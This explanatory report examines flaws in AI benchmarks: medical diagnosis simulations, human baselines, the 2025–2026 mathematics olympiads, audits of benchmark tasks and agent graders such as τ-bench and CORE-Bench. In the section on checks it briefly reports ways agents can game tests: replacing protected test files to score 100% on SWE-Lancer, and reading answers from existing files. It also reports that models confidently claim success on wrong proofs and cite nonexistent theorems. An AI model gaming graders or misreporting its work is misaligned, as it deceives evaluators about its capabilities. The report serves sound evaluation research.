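Every case in the NEJM set has a known diagnosis, usually an unusual one, so the benchmark can't show how often an AI would suspect a rare disease in someone who has a common one. If ten out of 10,000 patients with headaches have a rare illness, an AI that recognises it 83% of the time will find about eight of them. If it also wrongly suspects the illness in 2% of the other patients, it will raise about 200 false alarms, and only one alarm in 25 will be right. The 2% is invented, but the NEJM results don't rule it out. The emergency cases are a better guide to false alarms because they include more ordinary illnesses.

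The information is also tidier than in a hospital. The gatekeeper answers in clear written language, while real patients forget things, contradict themselves or leave out what embarrasses them. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that someone looks frightened or is breathing badly, which neither the AI nor the physicians could do here. This may have put the physicians at a greater disadvantage than the AI, because they are used to seeing their patients and a language model works entirely in text.

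The records of the emergency cases could give an AI clues that were much less obvious when the patient arrived. Nori and colleagues describe the records as close in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. By then the doctors usually know the diagnosis, and they may give more space to the symptoms and results that turned out to matter.

A correct diagnosis is also only one step in treatment. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study of real patients in emergency and hospital care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers there can at least observe delays, unnecessary tests and advice that doctors ignore.

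### How researchers report human baselines

Even under equal conditions, a comparison between models and people can mislead if very few people take part. *AgentClinic*, another benchmark in which models question a simulated patient, gave three physicians the same instructions and limits as the models. The physicians scored 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points, and eight of the 11 models scored within that range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models, at 62.1%, but the physicians were too few and their scores too varied to show whether it was better than doctors in general.

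Many benchmark reports include little information about how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images or other visual material. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score. One of the 49 stated how long people had to answer, and another gave their screen resolution. Both can affect the result, since a person who glances at a small, blurred chart will make mistakes even if they could otherwise understand it. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored higher because it was more capable or because people had too little time or could not see the images clearly.

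*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers disclose the number of people tested, how researchers recruited them, the conditions they worked under and any differences from the AI's test. If the human result is a different kind of statistic from the model's, developers should also justify that choice. Such a justification would have been useful at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, where the human and AI percentages measured different things.

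The same rules would have exposed the problem with GPT-4's percentile immediately, because OpenAI would have had to name the group of test-takers it was based on. They would have helped less with Microsoft's first study, because the restrictions on the physicians were public in 2025 and people still repeated the claim of a fourfold advantage without mentioning them. Developers could prevent some of these omissions by putting the conditions next to the number, for example "four times as accurate as generalists working without references".

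Sometimes a human baseline is impractical, for instance when a task would take a team of specialists several weeks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* then asks developers to explain why they have no baseline, to offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or earlier models' scores, and to say why it helps to interpret the result. The bar exam already had a good reference point, the pass mark of 270, which does not depend on who else sat the exam.

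## The 2025 mathematics olympiads: a failure generalised too soon

A test with sound tasks and careful marking can still lead to a conclusion that doesn't last. In March 2025, researchers gave six reasoning models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), an elite contest for school students. Every model earned less than 5% of the points, and the researchers concluded that language models were inadequate for rigorous mathematics. Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal.

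### Six problems and 144 proofs

Many mathematics tests for AI check only the final answer. The answer key can be wrong, as in FrontierMath, and a model can get credit for noticing a pattern in a few small cases and guessing that it continues. Olympiads require a proof, which has to cover every case. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* explains that a correct answer without a proof earns at most one of the seven points for an IMO problem.

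*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested the models within hours of the USAMO problems' release, so none of them could have seen the problems in training. Each model attempted each problem four times, giving 144 proofs. The four judges had been on their countries' IMO teams or had reached the last stage of selection. Two judges marked each proof without knowing which model had written it.

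The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 2.0 points out of 42, or 4.8%. None of the 144 proofs earned full marks. The team also had two of the models mark the proofs, using the judges' marking scheme and a correct solution.

| Model | Score from human judges | Score from o3-mini | Score from Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8% | 46% | 35% |
| Gemini Flash-Thinking | 4.3% | 25% | 34% |
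| Claude 3.7 | 3.6% | 45% | 44% |
| QwQ | 2.9% | 57% | 45% |
| o1-pro | 2.9% | 46% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 2.1% | 46% | 41% |

The models were therefore even worse at recognising bad proofs than the low scores suggest. With o3-mini as the judge, QwQ would have scored more than half the marks.

Faulty logic was the most common error. The models often called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it, or checked a few small numbers and assumed the result held for all numbers. They also tended to repeat the same wrong approach in all four attempts. One problem was to find every whole number k that makes a certain expression a whole number. QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers do, but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that rewards a model for producing one clearly marked final answer.

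### How far the conclusion reached

There is little reason to doubt the marking, but the conclusion was about "current LLMs" in general, and the evidence came from six models with one prompt. Four of the models also had a limit of 32,000 tokens, which may have cut some attempts short.

Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same month. A revised version of the paper includes it among eleven models, the best of which averaged around 30%. The limit in the revised version is 64,000 tokens, so the higher score may not be due entirely to the newer models. Petrov and colleagues still wrote that "substantial advances will be necessary" before models could meet the demands of high-level mathematics.

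Not everyone had read the March scores that way. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that its writer argued at the time that models like o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve many of the USAMO problems, and that minor improvements would probably be enough. In May, Google announced that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons for longer, had solved one of the contest's medium-hard problems.

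### Below bronze, then gold

The same research group runs MathArena, which tests models on new competitions as they take place. In July the group repeated the exercise with the IMO, under more generous conditions. Each model wrote 32 proofs for each problem and then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and people marked only the winner (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the models available at the time, with 13.3 points out of 42. A bronze medal required 19 points, and MathArena published the results under the title "Not Even Bronze".

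OpenAI announced its gold-level result on 19 July and Google followed on 21 July. Both scored 35 points. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold. The IMO certified Google's result. OpenAI had not entered, but says it tested its model under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no internet or other tools.

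These models were unreleased, so MathArena's scores for the public ones were still correct. The contest was also unusually favourable to the models. Epoch AI uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, which run from 5 (easy) to 50 ("brutal"). The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, writing its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

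Epoch AI therefore sees the gold medals mainly as progress in reliability, since each model had one submission per problem and made no logical slips in the five it solved. This progress is bigger than it may sound, because a model that solves each of five problems half the time will solve all five in one sitting only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). To have an even chance of solving all five, it must solve each one about 87% of the time.

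### Drafting, checking and revising

Two researchers soon showed how much a public model could do with a different harness. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first draft of a proof. They split the work into separate requests, each with its own token budget:

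1. The model writes a proof, with instructions to report a partial result if it can't find a complete one.
2. It reviews and improves the draft.
3. In a new request, it acts as a strict examiner and lists every error and every gap in the argument.
4. It revises the proof in response to the list, and the examiner checks it again.
5. The loop accepts a proof only after it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious faults keep turning up.

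The examiner has to distinguish errors that break the argument from steps that only need more explanation. One example in its instructions is the false rule that if A > B and C > D, then A − C > B − D. Since 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, the rule would imply that 2 > 3.

With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six IMO problems, and so did Grok 4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang give this as about 85.7%, although five out of six is 83.3%. In their first experiments, they told Gemini to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. They later removed these hints, and the loop still solved both problems, but with more computation.

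No official IMO marker graded these proofs, though Huang and Yang published them in full. Better evidence comes from the International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after they had released their code. MathArena ran the loop itself and scored it at 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the loop scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd.

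### Newer models, more computation and better elicitation

Between March and July, the models, the amount of computation and the way testers used the models all changed. Some comparisons isolate a single change better than others.

| What changed | Contest | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models, with a higher token limit | USAMO 2025 | under 5% | about 30% |
| Best of 32 proofs instead of one | IMO 2025 | under 10% (estimate) | 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
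| Loop instead of best of 32, same model | IMO 2025 | 32% | 83% |
| Loop instead of the model alone | University contest | 58% | 95% |

The second row shows the effect of computation most directly, but its first figure is rough. One MathArena judge looked through some of the unselected proofs and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the tournament.

The third row is the best evidence for elicitation, because the model was the same and the baseline had already used 32 drafts. It doesn't fully isolate elicitation, because the loop may also have used more computation than the tournament. Huang and Yang say only that they ran it "some number of times". The loop can turn a nearly correct proof into a correct one, while the tournament only chooses among finished proofs, and this probably explains much of the gain.

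Newer models were probably necessary too. The loop depends on a model that can find faults in a proof, and in March o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave generous marks to nearly worthless proofs. With those models, the loop might have accepted bad proofs. Huang and Yang did not try it with them, so it is unclear how much better the March models could have done.

The causes of the companies' own results are even harder to separate. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI credited general-purpose techniques and said it had not built its model specifically for the IMO. Google gave its model a collection of worked solutions and some general hints. Neither result shows what the same model would have scored with less computation or a plainer prompt.

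### The olympiads a year later

*Beyond Benchmarks* (MathArena, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Three models marked the proofs this time, and people then reviewed the marks. On two problems, the reviewers assumed that the three models had found every fault between them, so an error that all three missed would have gone unnoticed. But even if GPT-5.5 deserved no points on those two problems, it would still have scored about 65%.

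Other leading models did much worse on the same contest. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists 97.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. A tester who tried only Opus 4.6 that spring could have repeated the 2025 mistake of generalising too soon from poor results.

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) solved all six IMO problems for a perfect score of 42, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei also reported full marks. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026). Xiaohongshu says it received the problems after the contestants had finished, worked to a deadline and allowed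 no human help, and that the IMO's organisers marked the proofs.

School contests are no longer the limit, either, since OpenAI's models had also solved open problems in mathematics by that summer.

The March 2025 result still holds for the 144 proofs it covered, which came from six models given one prompt and a fixed token limit. The broader claim that language models cannot write rigorous olympiad proofs was wrong within four months. Petrov and colleagues limited their claim to "current" models and never said that models would always fail. But "current" included every model of the time, even some they had not tested, and the qualification did not allow for what the same models might do with more computation or a better harness.

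Huang and Yang drew a similar but more cautious conclusion from Problem 6, which none of their three models solved. They suggested that some kinds of complex combinatorics remained a significant hurdle for the models of the time. A single problem is thin evidence for that claim. The perfect scores of 2026 don't show whether it was right either, since the problems were different and the difficulty varies from year to year.

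### Confident wrong proofs

The sceptics were right that a wrong proof from a model can look just like a correct one. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but every model in the March study consistently claimed success. When Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't find a valid proof, it often cited theorems that don't exist, although Balunovic and colleagues saw less of this at the IMO than at the USAMO.

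Better models and repeated checks reduce the problem. If each check misses a fatal error 20% of the time and the misses are independent, all five checks in Huang and Yang's loop will miss it only about once in 3,000 cases (0.2^5). But the same model writes and checks the proof. If it has a blind spot, it may miss the same error every time, and then five checks are no better than one.

Problem 6 asked for the smallest number of tiles that could cover a large grid under rules that leave one square in each row uncovered. Gemini's published output gives 4,048, the obvious first guess, with an argument that no smaller number is possible, but a much smaller number is. The argument assumes that each tile lies entirely to one side of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right in another.

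An experienced olympiad judge can find such a mistake by comparing the proof with known solutions. Solutions to research problems are harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of solutions to these problems is "hard to establish without expert review". Writing a proof in Lean avoids most of this review, but most mathematicians would find the proof hard to read.

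## How common such flaws are and how they are found

The tests described so far became well known partly because they were flawed, so they can't show how common flaws are. To find out, researchers have to examine benchmarks that nobody had singled out as suspicious. They have done this by reading the papers that introduce benchmarks, looking for odd patterns in models' answers, and having an AI agent inspect the tasks. Each method misses some kinds of flaw.

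### Reading 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues, a team led from Oxford, started with 46,114 papers published through 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. The team used GPT-4o mini to discard off-topic papers, which left 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. To qualify, a paper had to introduce a new benchmark or substantially change an old one, and report how language models did on it. An expert then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

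| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compares the models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uses statistical tests or gives margins of error | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which researchers define differently. That left only about 41% of the papers with a widely accepted definition. The low figure for statistics matters most when models have similar scores. On a test with 100 questions, a lead of 84% to 80% is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be luck.

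The percentages are approximate. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

A bigger limit is that the experts read papers and did not re-mark answers. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, as a worked example and judge it "generally valid" despite some probable contamination. But Stanford researchers who checked how models' answers to GSM8K had been marked found a great many errors.

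### Questions that weak models get right and strong models get wrong

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, borrowed a method from the people who design school exams. If a benchmark's total score is a good summary of ability, a model with a higher total should be more likely to get any given question right. In the simplest version of this idea, the Rasch model,

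chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. On a question with z = 0, a strong model with θ = 2 succeeds 88% of the time and a weak one with θ = −1 succeeds 27% of the time.

Now suppose this is a multiple-choice question with four options, and the answer key lists a wrong one. If each model's errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, the strong model chooses the listed answer only 4% of the time and the weak model chooses it 24% of the time, so the weak model scores six times as high on this question. Across many models, scores on this question will tend to fall as scores on the other questions rise, and the method flags the question for an expert to check.

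Truong and colleagues applied this method to nine benchmarks, using published results from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark. In the worst benchmark, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed.

The answer to one GSM8K problem is the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the problem gives prices to two decimal places. In a Thai exam, scanning software had apparently misread a seven as a three, which left a question with no correct option. A safety test used "bird" as slang for a woman in a request for an offensive stereotype. Models that failed to recognize the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better.

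Truong and colleagues also inspected the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of the grader rather than the questions themselves. The grader belongs to HELM, the public leaderboard that supplied the results, so the same questions may work properly elsewhere.

The 84% is the share of flagged questions that were flawed in the benchmark where the method worked best. It doesn't measure how common flaws are among the hundreds of questions that nobody checked. The method can't flag a question that every model fails, because strong and weak models then get the same result. In very hard benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam, those are the questions most likely to have wrong answer keys. The method also misses a wrong key that strong models have memorised, because the pattern of results looks normal, and it may flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill.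 Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which a new benchmark won't have.

### An estimate across 168 benchmarks

The broadest estimate so far comes from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They took benchmarks that developers had used in five recent model launches, added others accepted at a major conference in 2025, and had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect the instructions, software and grading of 34,285 tasks. It flagged 25.7% of the tasks for a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, and another 15.1% for minor faults.

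| Field | Tasks flagged for a major fault |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 20.6% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety | 42.2% |

People who checked 56 of the major findings agreed fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%. Applied to the whole set, those rates would reduce the 25.7% to between 19% and 23%. But the AI auditor also misses faults. It had found 14 of the 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 independently repaired. About one task in five seems a fair guess, though both corrections come from small samples of well-known benchmarks.

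The flaw rates of FrontierMath (42%) and SWE-bench Pro (about 30%) are far above the averages for mathematics and coding, so the famous cases look worse than typical ones. Part of the difference is probably that people examined them more closely. Epoch AI first estimated that one FrontierMath problem in 20 was wrong, and a quick check of the other benchmarks might underestimate their flaws just as much. Wang and colleagues' auditor found more major faults when it could also read records of models attempting the tasks.

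### The airline agent that did nothing

Tests of agents have more parts that can fail, because an agent changes files, websites or databases and the grader has to judge the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent tests in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven of the ten had flawed tasks, which an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it, and seven of the ten had flawed grading.

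Their best-known example is *τ-bench*, from the company Sierra. An AI agent handles requests from a customer, played by a language model, and must follow a company's written policy. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the database should be unchanged at the end.

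Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty replies, and so never changes the database, passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used the 50 public airline tasks and reported scores of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3. GPT-5 therefore passed 15 tasks, compared with 19 for the agent that returns empty replies, so GPT-5 must have failed at least four tasks that could be passed by doing nothing.

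Refusing improper requests is part of the job, and those failures may be informative. But a single percentage mixes two abilities. An agent that refuses everything passes the 19 refusal tasks and none of the other 31, for a score of 38%. An agent that completes 15 of the 31 but gives in to the customer in 15 of the 19 refusal tasks would get the same score, though it would cause an airline very different problems. Scoring the two kinds of task separately would show the difference, although an empty reply should still not count as a refusal.

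The same benchmark also understated what agents could do. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read records of 13 models' runs and found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine had expected actions that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Excluding these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

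Repairs have been slow and piecemeal. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a later version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left ambiguous clauses in the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, with a workaround allowed in one and refused in the other. In November 2026, *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) still found 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench that gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. Such an agent would pass nearly half of the benchmark's airline tasks, which number 50 according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026).

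Other flaws that Zhu and colleagues measured also raised some scores and lowered others. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied too little. OSWorld, which tests computer use, understated one agent's score on web-browser tasks by 28 points because websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

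### Where CORE-Bench's missing 53 points were

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, rose from 42% to 95%, which shows how large an underestimate can be. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's creators, attributes the gain partly to the harness and partly to the grading.

| Conditions | Score | Gain |
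|---|---|---|
| Standard harness (CORE-Agent), original grading | 42% | |
| Claude Code as the harness, original grading | 78% | 36 points |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 95% | 17 points |

By this account, about two thirds of the gain came from the harness and one third from the grading. The creators re-marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth, which needed data from a web address that no longer worked.

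Some of the grading errors came from a sensible attempt to allow for random variation. The benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. If the code gave exactly the same number every time, the range contained only that number, and an answer with a tiny rounding difference was marked wrong. The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was built, which meant that few answers were good enough to expose the problem.

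The split between harness and grading is less firm than it looks in the table, because the creators measured the grading correction only with Claude Code. With the weaker harness, the grader may have had fewer correct answers to reject. The gap between the harnesses was also much smaller on CORE-Bench v1.1, a repaired version of the benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent and 89.7% with Claude Code, a gap of under eight points, or three tasks out of 39, compared with 36 points on the original version. The two versions contain different tasks, so this doesn't prove that the first estimate was wrong, but some of the apparent harness effect may have come from faulty tasks that caused more trouble in one harness than in the other.

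Claude Code was not better for every model. On the original benchmark, Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. On v1.1, Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% on v1.1 with CORE-Agent and 94.9% with OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI.

### Five checks

The easiest check is to run an agent that does nothing. If it passes a task that requires action, the task's grader is flawed. A grader can reject an idle agent and still be too lenient, so Zhang and colleagues also tested graders on correct solutions that they had slightly damaged by removing one step or changing one value. On 33 of 146 τ²-bench tasks, the grader rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one damaged solution.

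Testers can go further and try to cheat. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the files without knowing the password, and so score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

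Running a known correct solution checks whether a test rejects correct work. If the solution fails, the task is impossible, the grader is wrong or the software is broken. The tester has to run this check on the machines that will run the models. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the reference solutions for 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks failed their own tests, which they attribute to their setup and not to the benchmark. Repeating the run also exposes tests that pass one time and fail the next.

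A grader that demands the reference solution's exact wording or function names will always accept that solution, as SWE-bench's graders accepted the human repairs. Testing the grader with a different correct solution can expose the flaw. On MCP-Atlas, where a language model judges the answers, Zhang and colleagues reworded the reference answers without changing their meaning, and the judge rejected 47 of the 500.

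Transcripts show how an agent got its result. Reviewers can check failed runs for correct answers that the grader rejected, missing tools or ambiguous instructions, and can check whether the agent actually did the work in the runs that passed. CORE-Bench agents, for example, were supposed to run a paper's code, but in some tasks they could read the result in an existing file.

Language models can read thousands of transcripts, but people need to check the models' judgements. Kirgis and colleagues gave their AI readers the agent's answer and the official answer but withheld the grader's verdict so that it could not influence them. Transcript reading will still miss faults that nobody thought to look for, or that appear only in runs the testers didn't make.

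Testing a model with more than one harness shows whether a low score is due to the model or to the software around it. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro with two harnesses. With a simple harness that offered only a command line, the full model scored 50.5%, the mini version 38.3% and the even smaller nano version 37.4%. With Codex CLI, they scored 54.7%, 50.7% and 52.1%. Switching to Codex CLI cut the gap between the full model and mini from 12 points to four and put nano ahead of mini.

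Changing the harness can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench v1.1 with both CORE-Agent and another harness, OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task with at least one of the harnesses that Nadgir and colleagues tried. This is good evidence that none of the tasks was beyond the model, although luck also helps when only the best of several runs counts.

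The last check is to have experts solve a random sample of the tasks without seeing the official answers, so that they can't just accept the author's mistakes. The sample has to be reasonably large. If 10 of 50 tasks are faulty, the rate for the whole benchmark could be from about 11% to 33%. If none of 30 tasks are faulty, the rate could still be as high as 10%.

AI auditors are much cheaper than experts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) puts the cost of auditing 50 complex bioinformatics tasks with AI at under $15, and reports that the method found faults that human reviewers had missed. It makes sense to use AI auditors on every task and have experts check a sample that includes tasks the AI did not flag, so that they can estimate how many faults it missed.

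### What happens when only the failures are checked

Most audits start with failures because a strong model has few of them, they look odd, and its developer has an interest in getting them overturned. OpenAI began its review of SWE-bench Verified with tasks that o3 kept failing, and Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost no agent solved. This is an efficient way to find false negatives, but it leaves undeserved passes unreviewed.

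Correcting only one kind of grading error can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader rejects nine of its correct solutions and accepts eight of its 40 incorrect ones. The model scores 59, and correcting only the wrong rejections would raise its score to 68.

| What the auditors check | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% |
| Failures only | 68% |
| Passes only | 51% |
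| Both | 60% |

The original score was only one point too low because the errors almost cancelled out. Auditors who checked only the failures would correctly restore nine points, but this would leave the score eight points too high. If they did this for one model and not its rivals, they would also distort the ranking.

Checking only failed runs may have slightly inflated a score on CORE-Bench. The correction of Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95% restored credit for answers that had been rejected. Nadgir and colleagues later read passed as well as failed runs. They found errors, such as wrong answers or faulty grading, in 15 of the original 45 tasks, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, which the failed runs alone would not have revealed. On the repaired benchmark, the same model and harness scored 89.7%. The tasks had changed, and the difference between 95% and 89.7% is only about two tasks,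 so the earlier score was not badly wrong.

τ-bench could have a larger problem. After Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty airline tasks, 13 of the remaining 25 involved a customer pressing the agent to break the policy. If the right outcome in all 13 is an unchanged database, an agent that does nothing would score at least 52% on the cleaned set, up from 38% on the original and above the real agents' average of 40%. Removing tasks that were unfair to agents would have left a set in which doing nothing pays even better.

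How much the bias matters depends on which kind of error is more common, which varies by benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that dropping the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%, so models had mostly been failing those tasks. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found 91 faults that made the grader too lenient and 29 that made it too strict in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. These counts include only faults that a second AI reviewer tried and failed to refute. One grader checked only the totals, so it gave full marks to a data-processing job that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

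Checking passes doesn't have to take long. In the example above, eight of the model's 59 passes were undeserved. A random sample of 20 passes would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of those eight, and finding one is enough to show that the rest need checking too.
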